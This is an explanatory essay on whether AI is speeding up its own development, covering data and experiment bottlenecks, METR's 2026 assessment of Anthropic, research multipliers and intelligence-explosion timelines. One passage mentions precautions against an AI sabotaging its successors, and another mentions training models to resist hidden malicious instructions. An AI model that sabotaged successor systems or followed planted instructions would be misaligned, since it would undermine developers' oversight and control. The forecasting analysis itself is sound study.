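If training runs take 100 days, Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion in under ten months is unlikely, unless companies can make large gains without training new models from scratch. He thinks shorter runs would be less of a bottleneck. Eth and Davidson add that companies choose how long to train, and that rapid progress would make long runs less attractive because the model would be out of date by the time it was ready.

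So training time is a good reason to doubt a takeoff of a few weeks, but it doesn't explain well why one would take ten years. Ten years is enough for forty consecutive three-month training runs. A forecaster who attributes such a long takeoff to retraining has to explain why AI researchers would never manage to shorten the runs, or why superintelligence would take forty generations of models.

### Data from outside the data centre

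More chips won't give an AI the knowledge that experienced engineers have never written down. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks AI research also depends on a lot of such knowledge, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, developers would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt would fail, and they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects many such delays to add up to several years.

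Human experts are scarce too. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for training AI. To teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs people who are excellent at attacking models, and a limited number are available to hire. McIntyre says developers who try to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, made a related argument about AI research in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). He thinks progress comes largely from better data, which researchers find by exploring and following hunches. While building a model called Tülu 3, he and his colleagues found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also made it better at mathematics. Lambert calls this a lucky find and contrasts it with steadily improving a test score, which AI is good at. He also doubts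 that companies would give billions of dollars' worth of scarce chips to AI systems doing research, and he expects training in the physical world to be as slow as robotics.

Lambert predicted that AI would bring no obvious acceleration, which METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic now contradicts. But he was mainly arguing against multipliers of 100 and 1,000, which are far larger.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the opposing case. Today's algorithms might need millions of examples of every job, but AI could first become superhuman at AI research and then invent an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does. Developers could gather that many examples in months. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a neural network trained on chess is bad at Go, so a learning algorithm discovered inside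 a data centre could well work for jobs outside it.

If this is right, a shortage of data is partly a shortage of research. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so some algorithm can already learn this with very little data. If nobody finds a comparable algorithm for thirty years, much of that time would be spent searching for one, and the search belongs in the research total even if a forecaster describes the wait as a data bottleneck. Reed doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing such an approach, which is a doubt about the multiplier.

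Forethought expects two data problems to slow an intelligence explosion. The first is a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer design from the many tutorials, discussions and code that people wrote about it. If AI invents a replacement, that material won't exist, and a few papers won't teach the new design to an AI that learns less efficiently than people do. The second problem arises once AI surpasses human experts. Developers now improve their data by copying experts' work, but after that point AI will have to create better examples than any that exist.

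Forethought argues that these problems would slow each step by a similar proportion. If successive steps would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months, a 50% delay makes them 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and progress still accelerates. The two problems affect D differently. People can learn a new technique from a few papers, so the paradigm tax lowers the multiplier by slowing AI but not the human researchers in the comparison. The lack of superhuman examples would slow human researchers too, so it raises D by lengthening the remaining research for everyone.

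### Slowing down on purpose

A laboratory that intends to obey a rule can't get around it by using more AIs or smarter ones. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could agree not to let AI push software progress past some threshold, such as five times its recent pace, without first taking precautions. These might include security that can withstand government hackers, safeguards against an AI sabotaging its successors, and approval from outside experts for major decisions.

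AI researchers could still shorten a slowdown like this by helping to meet its conditions. If the rule requires better security, a million AI engineers might deliver it quickly. They couldn't shorten a rule that forbids further training until 2040, though a rival who ignores the rule could end the slowdown for everyone.

The AI multiplier can keep rising even when the pace of progress is capped. Suppose software improves at five times its recent pace for ten years. If human researchers working alone would have slowed to half their old pace by the end, AI has to multiply their speed by ten by then to stay at the cap. D is then more than 50 years, though far less than it would be if companies had let AI run at full speed.

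### The price of naming a bottleneck

A forecaster might expect AI to make research fifty times as fast and superintelligence to take ten more years, but deny that 500 years of human-only research remain, because laboratories will spend most of the decade waiting for experiments. This defence is legitimate, but the factor of fifty then describes how fast AI thinks, not how fast software improves.

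By Davidson's formula, if the balance between labour and experiments stays where it started, ten years can produce at most as much progress as 20 years of human-only research when ρ is −1, 57 years when it is −0.4, and 320 years when it is −0.2. A forecaster who expects a multiplier of fifty, or 500 years of progress in ten, would have to lower that forecast in all three cases.

The bottleneck might also appear partway through. If AI multiplies the pace of progress by fifty for one year, and a shortage of experiments then limits the multiplier to three for the other nine, D is 77 years. This forecast is coherent, but the forecaster has to say when the bottleneck begins, because each additional year at fifty instead of three adds 47 years to D.

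Forecasters who attribute slow progress to scarce experiments are making a testable claim. When research is close to the limit set by experiments, doubling the computing power for experiments would nearly double the pace of research, while doubling the number of AI researchers would barely change it. If a laboratory found the opposite, something else would be slowing its progress, and a hard problem would be one of the more likely explanations.

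## How much AI now speeds up its own development

If the research multiplier averaged 1.2 over the past year, human researchers without AI would have needed 1.2 years to make the same progress, or three years if it averaged 3. Forecasters who extrapolate from recent progress need to know which figure is closer to the truth, because one calendar year can represent very different amounts of research.

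They also need to know how much progress has accelerated. If AI makes research three times as fast as it would be without AI, but progress is no faster than it was two years ago, research has become three times as hard.

Researchers mostly infer how much AI speeds up its own development from things that are easier to measure, such as how long programmers take to finish a task, how much code they write and how quickly benchmark scores rise.

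### From faster programmers to faster research

Randomised trials give the cleanest comparison. In early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

A later trial suggested that AI had started to help. Developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, which makes them 1.22 times as fast, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. The uncertainty intervals for both estimates included no effect.

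METR thinks the true speedup was larger than it measured. Some developers found AI too useful to give up, so they refused to take part or held back the tasks they most expected it to speed up. Many also run several AI agents at once, so the hours spent on each task are no longer a good measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) therefore calls the method unreliable, though it had been the best experimental design.

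Code output is easier to observe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

In July, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about a researcher's total output. Kwa stresses that the conclusions are his own and that some colleagues disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

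His simplest model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding:

researcher uplift = (increase in code)^0.5 = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

*Researcher uplift* is how many times more useful work each researcher gets done. The formula assumes that AI helps only with coding, and that code and other work can partly replace each other. Kwa then varied how easily they can do so, which is shown as σ in the table. A higher σ means that code is a better substitute for thinking, writing and discussion.

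| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with σ, which measures how easily code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift time away from coding, so they need an enormous speedup per hour to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. This stability is partly luck, because the effect of σ nearly cancels when output rises about 7.4-fold.

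The data also rule out the most pessimistic case, in which researchers can do nothing useful with extra code until they have done a matching amount of other work. In that case, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled the amount of code they produced, but their output more than doubled.

Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. It could fall further if AI writes longer code for the same job. In the early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 would reduce it to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to roughly 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code that hardly matters, or writing it because coding has become fun.

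But AI probably helps with more than code. If it made all other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

The research multiplier is smaller than researcher uplift because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.5 then makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. Ho and Whitfill assumed that labour accounts for only a third of research output at OpenAI. With an exponent of one third, an uplift of 2.5 makes research only 1.4 times as fast.

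### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than Kwa calculated. In March 2026, the median respondent to a company survey said AI had quadrupled their output. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using the company's best internal model said it multiplied their output by around 12, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

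There are good reasons to discount these answers. The October figures came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Respondents put little effort into their answers, and making one employee faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

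Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that even if all employees truly worked four times as fast, AI progress would speed up only about 1.75 times. The post describes a fourfold gain as very unlikely.

A true twelvefold gain would make research almost four times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. The best estimate, discussed below, is that Anthropic's progress has only doubled in speed. Both figures could be right if research had become about twice as hard within a year, but it is more likely that poll respondents overestimated the gain.

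Anthropic also reported, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate this. Human researchers still supervise the work. Naam points out that the company's chart shows AI leading or collaborating on over 90% of research tasks, but completing none autonomously.

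The share of work that AI leads rose sharply, from 1% to 26%, but that share doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if nobody was waiting for the tasks Claude leads, and larger if Claude also sped up the tasks that people lead.

For most of the year, Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI was speeding up its overall progress were cautious. In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview put AI's effect "well short" of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In August, a public risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5x or more in September, and the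 one for Haiku 5.5 later put it at about 1.7x.

The private version of the August report was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below two, according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

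"Less than two" and "1.97" can both be accurate, but they give readers very different impressions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

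### Has progress itself accelerated?

We can also ignore how researchers work and look at how quickly their models improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested this on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score
- METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
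- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola (the fastest). A hyperbola rises ever more steeply and reaches infinity on a particular date. If a hyperbolic measure is 10 one year before that date, it is 20 six months before and 120 one month before.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

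Three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023, but two separate straight lines fit better than the hyperbola did. One line was for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the other was for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

This looks more like the effect of a new training method, which can make the line steeper once, than of a feedback loop, which should keep making it steeper. But several curves that keep accelerating fit nearly as well, so the test can't rule out a loop.

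WeirdML showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. WeirdML also gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which isn't what companies have been training them for. The other three measures cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much elsewhere.

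METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to gather more recent evidence. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records, and figures on headcount and AI use, and could interview about fifteen employees. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

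METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the staff on the project agreed with the central estimate.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include unreleased models. With only public models, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

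The result also depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the doubling, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

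Benchmarks have other problems too. Models now get nearly everything right on many of the tests in Anthropic's index, so those tests are less useful for measuring recent progress. The index is also skewed toward tasks with checkable answers. A company could double its progress on these tasks while improving much more slowly at choosing a research direction.

Reasoning models alone probably don't explain the doubling. Epoch AI traced the acceleration it found to the arrival of these models in 2024, but METR's comparison period already includes much of that change.

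### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

A company can progress faster for reasons other than AI, such as hiring better people, buying more chips or having a lucky idea. METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster, which makes extra chips an unlikely explanation. Its guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

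The 80% refers to the extra speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 without AI. AI then makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2), which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their November update. If AI supplied only half of the increase, it would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

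To get the research multiplier, we again have to leave out growth in computing power. If software would have supplied half of the progress made without AI, it has to improve about 2.3 times as fast:

0.6 + 0.6 × 2.3 ≈ 2

| Acceleration since the earlier period | Pace without AI | Effect of AI on overall progress | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
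| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Every row assumes METR's 80% and an equal split between software and computing power, so the true range is wider. Still, a multiplier of about 2 fits the evidence better than 1.1 or 10. Kwa's calculation starts from different data and gives a slightly lower figure, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because both rely on one company's records and on similar ideas about how much computing power matters.

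If the multiplier had been 2.3 throughout the past year, people without AI would have needed more than two years to match what Anthropic did in that time. The multiplier was probably lower earlier in the year, because METR's estimate of AI's share is for October, when that share was higher than in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check how METR reached its 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details about bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

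Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that revealing what drives the speedup would expose commercial secrets and help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

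METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models and acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. These ties give little reason to think METR exaggerated. The result surprised its own staff, and Greenblatt, who works elsewhere, had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

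There is no comparable assessment of OpenAI. In November, The Indian Express reported only that the company claimed "strong progress" towards building an AI researcher by March 2028. We can't infer from that target date how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research today.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A software intelligence explosion requires the multiplier to keep rising faster than research gets harder, even with a fixed supply of people and chips.

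*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the acceleration sustains itself only if each extra ECI point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the paper estimates that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

About 20 ECI points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Over 20 points, gains of 9% per point multiply research productivity by 5.6. In the model, keeping progress at the same pace requires gains of 15% per point, which multiply productivity by 16. With a fixed supply of people and chips, progress would therefore slow to about a third of its earlier pace, even though AI would be helping much more by the end.

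This calculation uses some of the evidence we just saw reason to distrust. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the true figure is below 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the return from each point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They describe the calculation as rough, and they published it in September, before METR's report.

Naam is more sceptical, arguing that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong (15 divided by 9). If both estimates describe the same quantity, at least one is wrong. A few good generations of models might be enough if Cunningham and colleagues are right, but reaching Naam's figure would probably take a conceptual breakthrough, as he expects.

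Naam's case relies partly on OpenAI's internal records. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. He estimates that they could complete tasks of around 15 minutes 80% of the time, and that this task length was no greater in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. Extrapolating from benchmarks would have suggested four hours or more.

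This is good evidence that AI wasn't close to doing OpenAI's research on its own, but weaker evidence about how much AI was speeding that research up. An assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save its user most of the day. METR learned at Anthropic that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and rarely by working fully autonomously.

METR's finding that progress has doubled doesn't refute either estimate, because Anthropic hasn't been working with fixed resources. Suppose that with each new point, research gets 15% harder, AI makes it 9% more productive, and extra staff and chips add another 8%. Together these gains come to nearly 18%, so progress accelerates. If the company stopped hiring and buying chips, the 9% from AI wouldn't offset the 15%, and progress would slow by about 5% with each point.

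Progress can accelerate even if training compute grows no faster than before. Steady compute growth could have been offsetting most of the rising difficulty all along, so that a moderate contribution from AI was enough to cause the acceleration.

METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that looked likely to stop progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and Anthropic redacted the details. The finding is weak evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments will stop the acceleration by the end of 2027. It doesn't show whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more chips.

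### How much research is left?

All of these measurements come from before takeoff, since METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Even an exact multiplier for 2026 wouldn't show how much research separates the first seed AI from superintelligence, which might be as much as humans would do without AI in one year or in a thousand.

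The threshold of 15% does contain some information about difficulty. It implies that if people worked without AI and with fixed computing power, each ECI point would take about 15% longer than the last. Suppose the first point takes them a month:

| Further ECI points | Human-only time |
|---|---|
| 20 | 8.5 years |
| 40 | 150 years |
| 60 | 2,400 years |

These figures only illustrate how fast the total grows, because the 15% might not stay constant and nobody knows which ECI score, if any, corresponds to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI software, from broad ones that matter in the wider economy. If AI became much better at narrow tasks without improving much at broad ones, which is possible, a rising benchmark score wouldn't mean superintelligence was any closer.

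Better measurements of today's multiplier would also do less to settle the date than we might expect. Here is how long superintelligence would take if the multiplier keeps doubling at a steady rate from its present value:

| Multiplier today | Doubles every | Years if 10 human-only years remain | Years if 100 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | year | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 2 | year | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | year | 1.7 | 4.6 |
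| 1.2 | six months | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 2 | six months | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 3 | six months | 1.2 | 2.8 |

Raising today's multiplier from 1.2 to 3 brings superintelligence forward by about seven to fifteen months. Cutting the remaining research from 100 years to 10 brings it forward by one and a half to three years. How fast the multiplier grows also matters, especially if a lot of research remains, and a single visit to one company can't establish that rate. If METR or somebody else repeated the assessment every few months with the same measures, forecasters could estimate the rate from data, though they would still have to guess how much research remains.
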